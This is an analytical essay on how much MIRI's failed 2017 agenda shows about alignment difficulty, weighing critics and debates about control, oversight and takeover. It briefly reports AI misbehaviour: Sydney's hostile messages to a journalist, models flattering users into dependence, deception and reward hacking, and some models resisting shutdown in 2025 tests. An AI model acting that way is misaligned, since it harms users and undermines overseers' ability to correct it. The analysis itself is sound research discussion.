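| | Weak team | Strong team |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if alignment is moderately hard | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of failure if alignment is very hard | 99% | 99% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.1 | 3.3 |
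| Probability that alignment is very hard, after a failure | 52% | 77% |
| Probability that alignment is very hard, after a success | 9% | 1% |

For the weak team, even odds become 1.1 to 1, or a probability of 52%, so the person has learned almost nothing. For the strong team, the odds become 3.3 to 1, or 77%. A success by the weak team would have been much more informative than its failure, because hardly anyone expected it to succeed.

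A strong team can also fail because it chose the wrong approach. Suppose there was an even chance that MIRI's approach could not have worked but another would have. A strong team would then fail on a moderately hard problem 65% of the time, because it would fail every time its approach was wrong and 30% of the time otherwise. Its failure would raise the probability that alignment is very hard by every approach to only 60%.

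These estimates should predate the outcome, because almost any team looks weak after it fails. Two outside assessments of MIRI meet this condition.

### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, and its budget was about $2 million when Open Philanthropy investigated it in 2016. Soares said that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. The larger budget would have paid for nine core researchers and four to eight people in supporting roles.

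Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous eighteen months. All were on agent foundations, and four were about logical uncertainty. The reviewers were eight academics and four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. They mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a proof-checking system can reason about its own logic. Its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the five results together to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years.

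The review suggests that MIRI belongs with the weak team in the table, but there are reasons to give it less weight. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection of work that favoured newer staff and avoided older work that Christiano might have helped to write. The fifth result, logical induction, had not yet been written up. It was reviewed only by Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, after they heard a presentation.

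MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about its progress, just as a weak team's failure is weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because both were likely either way. But a group whose work was unimpressive could have made the same prediction. The best support for MIRI's explanation is that Christiano, who had thought about these subjects for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about its work.

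The team that failed in 2020 was also better funded than the one Open Philanthropy had reviewed. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, and by 2020 MIRI was spending over $7.4 million a year. Someone might reasonably give the 2017 programme better odds than the review suggests, although outsiders were never able to review its results.

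### Dewey's estimate of 25%

Dewey spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda and published his view in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, that some mistakes in an advanced AI's design could be catastrophic, and that developers should worry if they couldn't describe what their system was doing. But he doubted that MIRI's theory would help them do this, and tentatively put the chance that it would apply to early advanced AI at 25%.

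He had found no case in which anyone used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. AIXI came closest to what MIRI wanted, but nobody seemed to have used it this way, though two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work. He also thought the axioms might require too much computation, or describe an AI in terms that didn't fit how it worked. The lack of enthusiasm among AI researchers lowered his estimate to about 20%. It fell to about 10% when he considered that AIs might instead learn to reason from human examples and feedback, which would leave less for MIRI's theory to contribute.

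Dewey's 25% is the chance that a finished theory would have been useful, not the chance that MIRI would finish one. MIRI's chance of solving alignment this way is the product of the two. If alignment was moderately hard, and MIRI had a 20% chance of finishing the theory in time and the finished theory had a 25% chance of being useful, the chance of success was only 5%. Someone who began with even odds that alignment is very hard would therefore raise that estimate to just 51% after MIRI failed.

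Dewey didn't think his doubts settled the matter. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers championed it, so he knew that good work could lack supporters. He also thought MIRI's view had more than a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own.

Soares replied that some small mistakes early in a design are very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice was still causing security holes decades later. Soares hoped that basic theory would help AI developers avoid similar mistakes. If he was right, alignment is harder for everyone who has to work without the theory MIRI failed to finish. But MIRI's failure to finish it isn't evidence that the theory was needed.

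### Christiano's objection

In a June 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano argued that Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is so difficult came largely from his own experience working on it. Christiano gave this experience little weight, because society had put very little effort into the problem. He also thought MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most problems that established research fields routinely solve. He therefore did not consider its failure to find a formula for corrigibility much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.

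Christiano in effect compared MIRI to the weak team. He was better placed to judge than most critics, since he had worked with MIRI's researchers and had been the most favorable of Open Philanthropy's advisers. But his objection gives no reason to think that alignment is easy. He wrote that people mostly don't know how hard it is, that it may well be very hard, and that they may fail even if it is easy. Someone who accepts this view should keep roughly the estimate of the difficulty they had before MIRI began, unless they have other evidence for changing it.

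### Pope's objections

In 2023, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, replied to Yudkowsky's *Bankless* interview. Several of his points bear on what people can learn from MIRI's failure, although he was mostly attacking Yudkowsky's arguments rather than the inference from MIRI's record that alignment is hard.

Pope listed eleven ambitious ideas for getting better performance out of computers. Researchers had let neural networks edit their own weights, trained networks to train other networks, bred designs by simulated evolution and copied the way biological neurons learn. Most of these ideas hadn't worked as well as the standard methods. Pope wanted to show that those methods would be hard to displace, but his list also suggests that the 2017 programme was unlikely to succeed. A large and well-funded field had rarely found anything better than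 ordinary gradient descent. MIRI was willing to accept a slower method, which made its task easier, but the method also had to be understandable. A small group would probably have failed at this whether or not alignment was hard.

Pope also objected to how Yudkowsky reasoned about being wrong. In the interview, Yudkowsky had said that someone building a rocket for the first time will certainly be wrong about something, but that it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope compared Yudkowsky to a commentator who says somebody else's rocket is doomed. If the commentator is wrong about how rockets work, the rocket's chances go up. Matthew Gray, a reader who disagreed with much of Pope's essay, answered that Yudkowsky had been talking about the engineer who builds the rocket. An engineer who misunderstands a design usually finds that it works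 less well than expected.

MIRI tried to design a safer kind of AI and also predicted that other people's designs would fail. Soares thought the 2017 programme might have failed because the theory behind it was flawed. If MIRI's pessimism about other approaches relied on the same theory, such a flaw would be a reason to trust that pessimism less. The programme's failure could then make alignment look easier by other approaches, even though it made MIRI's own approach look worse.

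Pope also cites the generative adversarial network, a way of training image generators in which one neural network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. In an argument with Christiano, Yudkowsky had assumed that this method was too finicky to have worked on the first try. According to its inventor, Ian Goodfellow, it did work on the first try, in less than a day. Gray conceded the point but had heard rumors that many people had tried similar ideas before and failed. He thought Goodfellow might have been unusually good at this. If the rumors are true, many failed attempts came before a solution that took Goodfellow less than a day.

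### Did others fail on the same problems?

One reply to Christiano is that others failed too. Outside mathematicians came to MIRI's workshops on the shutdown problem without solving it, and in 2021 Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who had. Many failures by weak teams can together be stronger evidence that alignment is hard than any one of them. If each failure has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and they are independent, five have a combined ratio of 1.6, which raises a 50% probability to 62%. Twenty have a combined ratio of 6.7, which raises it to 87%.

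However, the mathematicians worked on MIRI's version of the problem, often with its assumptions about what an agent is, so one bad assumption could have made them all fail. A later paper reports a construction that meets most of MIRI's conditions for corrigibility in the simple model, which suggests that the earlier failures were less informative than they seemed.

Yudkowsky's description of the field also weakens this reply. In 2021 he said that nearly everyone was avoiding the hard problems at the center of alignment because "people like to do projects that they know will succeed", which he thought ruled out real research from the start. He considered Christiano's foundational ideas wrong, but said that if there were another ten people like Christiano, "something might go right". Yudkowsky's complaint supports Christiano's claim that society had made very little effort. If so few people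 had seriously tried, the rest of the field's lack of progress is weak evidence about how hard the problems are.

### Obstacles that would stop anyone

A better reply is that MIRI found specific obstacles. Gray had used the example of building a bridge to the Moon. An engineer who fails because no known metal is strong enough might hope for a stronger one, but the Moon also moves relative to the Earth, so a rigid bridge of any material could not stay attached at both ends. Once someone has noticed this, the first team's skill no longer matters.

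Some of MIRI's results don't depend on how capable its team was. The Löbian obstacle, for example, would stop any team from building an agent that acts only on proofs and fully trusts a copy of itself. But such a result covers only agents that fit its assumptions, and Demski later turned to agents that don't. It is therefore strong evidence that one approach won't work. To show that alignment is hard under any approach, MIRI would need to find an obstacle that all approaches face.

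Yudkowsky thinks there are such obstacles. In the 2021 discussion, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested that developers run an AI only after proving that it will stay within safe limits. He pointed out that checking proofs takes little computing power, and that an early AI prover had already proved 56% of the theorems in one library. Yudkowsky asked, "What kind of theorem? What the heck would it say?" Omohundro later gave the example of a robot butler, saying that developers could describe the house and the robot's position precisely and prove that the robot will never leave the premises.

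Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. A proof about a neural network might limit the rounding errors in its calculations, but he was worried about whether the system was trying to harm people, and nobody knew how to express that as a statement about the network's billions of numbers. Even with a more readable kind of AI, someone would have to show that the goal in the proof matched what people meant by it. AI can now prove far harder theorems than it could in 2021, which helps with Omohundro's plan but doesn't answer this objection.

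The objection is serious, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on MIRI's record. Someone who already finds it convincing should be careful not to count MIRI's failure as separate evidence, since the obstacle may have caused the failure.

Pope doubted that people can tell so easily when a proposal has met a fatal obstacle. In computer security, it's clear whether somebody has broken into a system, but in alignment people usually disagree about whether an argument has broken anything. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training AIs to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then rewarding more intelligent AIs for making people happy. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope didn't think Hibbard's plan would work either, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky was assuming a trained AI will pursue whatever scores best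 on its reward, which Pope thought was false. Showing that the plan would fail under that assumption doesn't show that the assumption is true.

Experiments don't always settle such disputes either. Some researchers worried that gradient descent could produce self-reinforcing patterns that take over the training process for their own ends. One person built an artificial example with 16 adjustable numbers in which this happened. More than two years later, Ulisse Mini raised that to 1,000, still far fewer than in a real network, and got very different results. People still disagreed about what either experiment meant for real systems.

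### Problems that MIRI chose because they were hard

MIRI looked for problems that other people were neglecting, and its leaders criticized researchers who picked easier ones. A group that does this should expect to fail more often than one that chooses problems it can solve. MIRI's failures show that the problems it chose were hard, as it already believed, but they don't show that alignment is hard unless aligning an AI requires solving those problems.

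In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers generally doubted that solving the problems in MIRI's theoretical agenda was crucial for reducing the danger from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. MIRI thought a catastrophe was very likely without substantial progress on many of these problems. This disagreement matters more than any estimate of the team's ability. If developers can't avoid the problems, the difficulty of the problems is part of the difficulty of alignment. Otherwise, even a much better team could have failed without showing much about how hard alignment is.

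Yudkowsky's strawberry task raises the same question. Pope argued that it is unusually hard to give an AI the single goal of copying a strawberry, because there are almost no examples of anyone doing this, while there are many of people following instructions, doing research and avoiding harm. He would first train an AI on those broader goals and then ask it to copy the strawberry. If this works, the difficulty of creating an AI with one narrow goal comes mostly from how Yudkowsky set the task. Yudkowsky would answer that good behaviour learned from such examples may not last once an AI is much more capable, and MIRI's failure to build a strawberry-copying AI is not evidence for or against that.

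### What secrecy does to the estimate

Unlike outsiders, MIRI's leaders saw what the 2017 programme tried and what came of it, so they might justifiably learn more from its failure than anyone else can. Even so, Soares still couldn't say why it had failed. MIRI warned that its published research was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole", so outsiders can't safely use it to judge the unpublished work.

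Someone in this position can average over the possibilities. If they think MIRI was equally likely to be the weak or the strong team in the table, the chance that it would fail on a moderately hard problem was 60%. The ratio is then 99/60, or 1.65, and a 50% chance that alignment is very hard rises to 62%. The failure should also raise their estimate of the chance that MIRI was the weak team from 50% to 59%.

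This calculation treats the failure as the only evidence outsiders have. MIRI's leaders have also published many arguments, but some of their reasons may remain private or unstated. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), an unpersuaded reader supposed that Yudkowsky had more detailed intuitions than he had articulated, but said they "aren't really accessible to me". Such intuitions might be the most valuable thing he gained from years of failed attempts. People who trust his judgment can give them some weight, but can't check whether they came from real obstacles or from the theory, which may have been flawed.

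If anyone at MIRI wrote down beforehand how likely the 2017 programme was to succeed, publishing that estimate would help outsiders judge how surprising its failure was, without revealing any algorithms.

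## From MIRI's own failure to pessimism about every approach

In December 2020, MIRI announced that its 2017 programme had largely failed. It said that its research leaders also remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the proposals they had seen from other researchers, and that whatever they tried next was unlikely to resemble the work popular elsewhere.

MIRI's leaders thus believed that their own approach had failed, and also that other approaches would fail for reasons of their own. The failure is poor evidence about the other approaches, but it can still change how much hope is left overall. Suppose somebody gives MIRI's approach a 20% chance of working and each of two rivals a 2% chance, and suppose the three are independent. The chance that at least one works is

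1 − 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 23%.

Once MIRI's approach has failed, this person puts the chance of success at about 4%, although their opinion of the rival approaches hasn't changed. Somebody who had given each of the three approaches a 20% chance would only drop from 49% to 36%. These numbers are invented, but they show how losing one approach can make people much more pessimistic if they never expected much from the others.

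### What Yudkowsky said about other approaches in 2021

In the September 2021 chat *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky praised a few people, such as Christiano, Olah and Armstrong, but saw the rest of the field as "a vast desert" of work that seemed "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He doubted that more money would help, because it would pay for more work of the same quality.

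Most of Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism had nothing to do with MIRI's record. For example, one popular plan is to have people check what an AI produces, with help from other AIs. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to prevent a catastrophe would have to do something like design molecular machines, and people cannot look at a DNA sequence and tell what the resulting proteins will do. They could rely on the AI's explanation of its design only if they already had reason to trust the AI, because a superintelligence could write a convincing false explanation.

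Yudkowsky thought that using AI only for work people could check would take far too long. He also objected to Christiano's iterated amplification and distillation. In this method, people and AIs slowly work out answers together, then developers train a faster AI to give the same answers and use it to help with the next, harder round. Because gradient descent is imperfect, Yudkowsky expected the faster AI to depart from the slow process in some places, without anyone knowing where.

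He also objected more generally to plans that don't say what task the AI is for. Their supporters can imagine a strong AI when asked whether it would be useful and a weak one when asked whether it would be dangerous. Once they fill in the details, he thought, the AI usually turns out to be too weak to help or too strong to be safe.

This is a good test for any plan, but the result depends on what the AI is supposed to achieve, and Yudkowsky had a pivotal act in mind. If governments or companies can hold each other back by ordinary means, a much weaker AI might be useful, and there may be a wide range of AIs that are capable enough to help but too weak to be deadly. AI can also do very difficult work that people can check without trusting it, as the computer-checked proofs of 2026 show. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous machine, so this doesn't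 answer Yudkowsky, but it does show that more kinds of work are checkable than his example of generating pictures of cats suggested.

### "Death with dignity"

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the announcement "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke. Rob Bensinger explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the only jokes were the title and a final answer that pretended the rest was a joke. The pessimism was real, but MIRI had not adopted it as a policy. The degree of pessimism also varied within MIRI. In a survey Bensinger ran a year earlier, five of its researchers put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

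Yudkowsky proposed to measure dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If *p* is the chance of survival, this is

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

so anything that doubles the odds adds one unit. At even odds, one unit raises the chance of survival from 50% to 67%. When the chance is 0.1%, it raises it to about 0.2%. Yudkowsky wanted people to value both improvements equally, so that they would keep working when success looked very unlikely and wouldn't cheer themselves up by assuming something false. He hoped that if he was wrong about some basic point in a way that made alignment easier, they would then be in a position to use the opportunity.

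He wrote that MIRI "didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't". He was glad it had tried, because otherwise people might have died wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough. This modest lesson counts against the hope that alignment would be easy for the first group to work on it seriously. He gave separate reasons for dismissing everyone else.

Olah's work, for example, might at best allow somebody at an AI company to warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know how to build a system that wouldn't deceive them. With rivals close behind and the evidence uncertain, the managers would carry on. This prediction depends as much on how companies behave as on the technology. If regulators could see the same warning and had the power to act on it, Olah's methods might be very useful even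 if nobody knew how to fix the system.

Yudkowsky also advised readers to discount a plan's apparent chance of success heavily. He said that in a field like this, a plan that looked 40% likely to work really had a 0% chance, and even one he thought would definitely work might have a 50% chance. The 2017 programme, which MIRI thought had "a shot", shows why some discount is sensible. But a discount this large lets someone reject nearly any plan without finding a fault in it.

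Bensinger's explanation gives some evidence of where the pessimism came from. In 2014, before Soares ran MIRI, he reportedly gave only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate of humanity's chances later rose above 10%, after a conference in Puerto Rico where some important people impressed him with their understanding of the problem and their willingness to cooperate. It fell again when politics got worse and he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. In this account, at least, his estimate changed with his opinion of other people, and MIRI's own results played no part.

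### Soares on the plans of others

Two months after the April announcement, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, his long list of lethal difficulties. In July, Soares explained why he thought a variety of research proposals neglected the "sharp left turn" he had predicted. He also named some proposals he thought had promise.

Soares was pessimistic in large part because almost nobody was working on the challenges he thought most central, above all how to aim an AGI at anything. He called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because he considered alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. His pessimism about other approaches was therefore partly about how researchers spent their time, which they could change.

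Christiano's research group proposed training an extra part of a neural network, called a reporter, to tell people truthfully what the rest of the network knows. Soares worried that the reporter would stop working just as the AI became much more capable. A defender of the idea replied that this was little more than saying researchers might not succeed. If Soares meant that the AI would start to gain knowledge by some process other than gradient descent, and that the reporter would have to keep up with this process too, the defender considered that a known part of the problem. The defender found Soares's arguments too vague to be worth much discussion, but could understand why Soares might say the same about the group's hopes.

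Here the lack of detail weakens Soares's case more, because he was the one predicting a failure at a particular moment. A worked example in which a reporter succeeds on a weaker system and fails on a stronger one would have given the group something to fix.

### An obstacle that every approach shares

MIRI's failure would matter more to other researchers if they faced the same obstacle that stopped MIRI. The best candidate for such an obstacle is that nobody understands how trained neural networks work internally. In 2022 Bensinger called this the biggest obstacle to alignment. He thought most of the promising work lay in learning to interpret existing networks or in finding other methods that produce more interpretable systems.

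The 2017 programme looked for alternatives to gradient descent but didn't find a usable one, so for now developers still have to deal with opaque networks. This failure doesn't show that people can't learn to read networks, or that they can't make a network safe without reading it. Yudkowsky expected both efforts to fail, but he could be wrong about either even if no alternative to gradient descent exists.

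### Shimi's complaint

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, reacted angrily to the published chat. He wrote that MIRI had kept to its own kind of theory through years of progress in deep learning instead of taking up prosaic alignment, the attempt to align AI built with today's methods. This suggested to him that MIRI was too attached to one way of seeing the problem. He imagined founders of cancer research who decided that only very advanced mathematics, and never experiments on cells, could produce a cure, and who declared cancer incurable when the mathematics proved too hard.

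Shimi said that every other researcher he knew, including Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI, thought prosaic alignment was possible, even if very hard. He also thought MIRI's reputation was doing harm. He had mentored three people who cared about alignment and could think well about it, but who believed they had to learn a lot of mathematics first.

Richard Ngo replied that Shimi had conflated two disagreements, one about how hard alignment is and one about how powerful the prosaic methods are. In Ngo's version of the story, Yudkowsky is worried about ageing, and other people say they agree with him but then propose treating cancer with radiotherapy. They may be right about radiotherapy, but it won't stop ageing. Ngo also said that relying on how many people held a view was risky, because most machine learning researchers didn't think alignment was much of a problem. Another reader thought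 he had overstated this, and cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of AI researchers called it an important problem.

When someone asked which prosaic alignment work might lead to success, Shimi listed projects by Christiano, Armstrong, Hubinger and others. Bensinger noted that Yudkowsky had just praised two of these people, and that MIRI was paying Armstrong and employing Hubinger. Shimi and Yudkowsky largely agreed about which work was best, but Yudkowsky thought that even the best work, including MIRI's, had hardly improved humanity's chances.

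Ngo later persuaded Shimi to apologize. Shimi regretted his tone and his attack on MIRI's research. He had taken Yudkowsky to mean that other researchers were consciously faking, but now thought Yudkowsky had meant something closer to a lack of full commitment to solving the problem. Shimi did not withdraw everything, and wrote that the underlying issues still mattered a lot to him.

His cancer story is unfair in one respect, because MIRI had tried more than one kind of mathematics. It had also taken up machine learning in 2016 and spent years writing experimental software. The story is more accurate about what MIRI did after it lost hope in the 2017 programme, when its leaders chose not to put their main effort into the methods that AI companies were using.

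### Why not try it anyway?

Another reader compared MIRI to someone who wants more muscle, studies nutrition and their own genes, and concludes that exercise is hopeless. The reader said that this person could still go to the gym for a month and see whether it worked. The reader suggested that MIRI's senior researchers spend an hour a month attacking a problem such as deception in neural networks and publish a transcript whether or not they made progress.

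In reply to a related complaint, Bensinger said that MIRI had always been eager to run experiments when it saw a way to test something important. Yudkowsky mainly doubted how much experiments could teach. When somebody asked about testing whether larger models cope better with unfamiliar data, he wasn't interested in the answer, because AGI will by definition be better at unfamiliar problems. He wanted to know whether its alignment would carry over as well. He thought researchers wouldn't see anything much like the full problem until they were almost out of time.

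Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016, thought this was the real disagreement. He expected to learn more about alignment from nearly any experiment than people at MIRI expected to, so he wanted more experiments, while they wanted more thinking. He offered to pick some examples to bet on. This was a better proposal than the gym, where a month of failure would have surprised nobody. If both sides wrote down what they expected from the same experiment, they could see whether MIRI's theory predicted anything that other people's theories did not.

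### Did MIRI notice that AI had changed?

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares extended the pessimism to every current or foreseeable method and concluded that governments should halt AI development. MIRI had argued for years that developers can't choose the goals of a network they train and that nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. The book starts from these two points and also argues that humanity will get only one chance to align an AI that is able to take over. It compares researchers who think they can manage this to alchemists announcing "grand philosophical principles" for turning lead into gold.

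In *More Was Possible*, a review published that September, Clara Collier objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had learned nothing from the rise of deep learning. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined AIs that people coded by hand, and he was skeptical of neural networks for a long time, which he has admitted was a mistake. The book treats the fact that AIs are now "grown, not crafted" as a reason to expect alien values. But he had already reached that conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to craft AIs, because he thought an AI's values would change drastically while it rapidly improved itself. Collier thought training might even make things better, because today's models learn from human writing.

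A reader repeated the charge in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, adding that Yudkowsky had never publicly explained why he changed his mind about deep learning. In January 2026 the reader warned that some of these recollections were unreliable. Sabien, a MIRI employee who said he was not speaking for Yudkowsky, replied that the choice between deep learning and older methods "was never a crux". You can know that a chess program will beat you without knowing its moves. Yudkowsky had argued that alignment would be hard even if a machine's makers fully understood its parts. Makers now understand much less, so deep learning "makes it worse".

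This answers part of the charge, since an argument can lead to the same conclusion about two kinds of machine without being careless about either. Yudkowsky had also changed some of his views in public. In the 2021 chat, he said he was unpleasantly surprised that a system with such a simple design could handle many kinds of problem. He now thought AI might become very capable without rewriting itself, and might stay for a while at an interesting level below superintelligence. He also guessed that AGI would look more like MuZero, a program that taught itself board games, than like the language model GPT-3, which he thought didn't scale. That guess was half right at best. Language models kept improving with more computing power, though developers then added training by reward, which MuZero had used.

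But the choice of method must have mattered more than Sabien suggests. Sabien allowed that it would matter if some design "might make reliable alignment possible at all", and MIRI spent about three years on the 2017 programme hoping to find one. The method was crucial to whether MIRI thought anyone could make AI safe, even if it wasn't crucial to whether AI is dangerous. So Collier was right to want an account of how learning from human writing changes the problem. Sabien said that the book's online supplement gives one.

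Collier also argued that the claim about having only one chance depends on AI becoming superhuman very suddenly. If it improves gradually, she said, people can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems. Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, replied that people have only one chance however fast AI improves. If an asteroid is heading for Earth and there is time for one attempt to deflect it, he argued, people have only one chance, however many spacecraft they have flown before. He considered current research relevant but insufficient. Collier answered that she had never said gradual progress would definitely save anyone. She thought there was a strong argument that it might, and that the book hadn't dealt with that argument properly.

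Harms is right that practicing on weaker systems doesn't give us a second chance with the dangerous one. How much the practice helps depends on how closely those systems resemble the dangerous one, and he said it was hard to know whether the first dangerous AI will be much like current models. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't justify being nearly certain that everyone will die.

### How well current models behave

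Christiano had compared training to animal breeding rather than, as is usual, to evolution, because breeders select for temperament and evolution did not select people for friendliness. He thought that if careful people bred humans for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction, those traits would eventually fail, but probably only at levels of ability far above the present human range. If training works as well as breeding, AIs might remain trustworthy for long enough to help people align later AIs.

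The results of training so far provide some evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage and sent jealous, angry messages when that failed. By September 2025, Collier noted, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility of that kind was extremely rare. She admitted that models still flattered some users into dependence or even psychosis. This failure is serious but not alien, since flattery keeps people using a product. She also agreed that the methods that had worked on chatbots might not work on far more capable systems.

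Sabien thought events were confirming MIRI's predictions, citing deception, hacking and AIs that pursue a poor substitute for the intended goal. The 2025 shutdown tests support both sides, since some models resisted much as MIRI would have expected, but clear enough instructions nearly eliminated the resistance. The 2026 experiments on Thornley's proposal are more encouraging, because what the language models learned carried over to unfamiliar settings.

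Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) criticized the book for offering so little evidence of this kind. One reader defended the book, arguing that a logical argument doesn't need experiments and that critics dismiss the experiments as too artificial anyway. Both points are reasonable, but an argument about what training will produce must assume something about how training works, and experiments can test that assumption.

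Good behavior from current models is roughly what everybody expects. Harms pointed out that a model too weak to take over has no use for plans to do so, and might never form any. If so, good behavior is only weak evidence against MIRI's view. Bad behavior is also weak evidence for it, because researchers who work on prosaic alignment expect current models to misbehave too, and study them for that reason. People can count deception in today's models as support for MIRI's view only if they would have counted its absence against that view.

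A more informative test would be to take a correction that worked on one generation of models and see whether it still works on the next, without retraining. Yudkowsky's theory predicts that such corrections will fail as models become more capable, while Christiano's comparison with breeding suggests that they should last for some time. A long run of successes would be hard to reconcile with the claim that people learn almost nothing about stronger systems from working on weaker ones, though it would not prove that the last and most dangerous step was safe.
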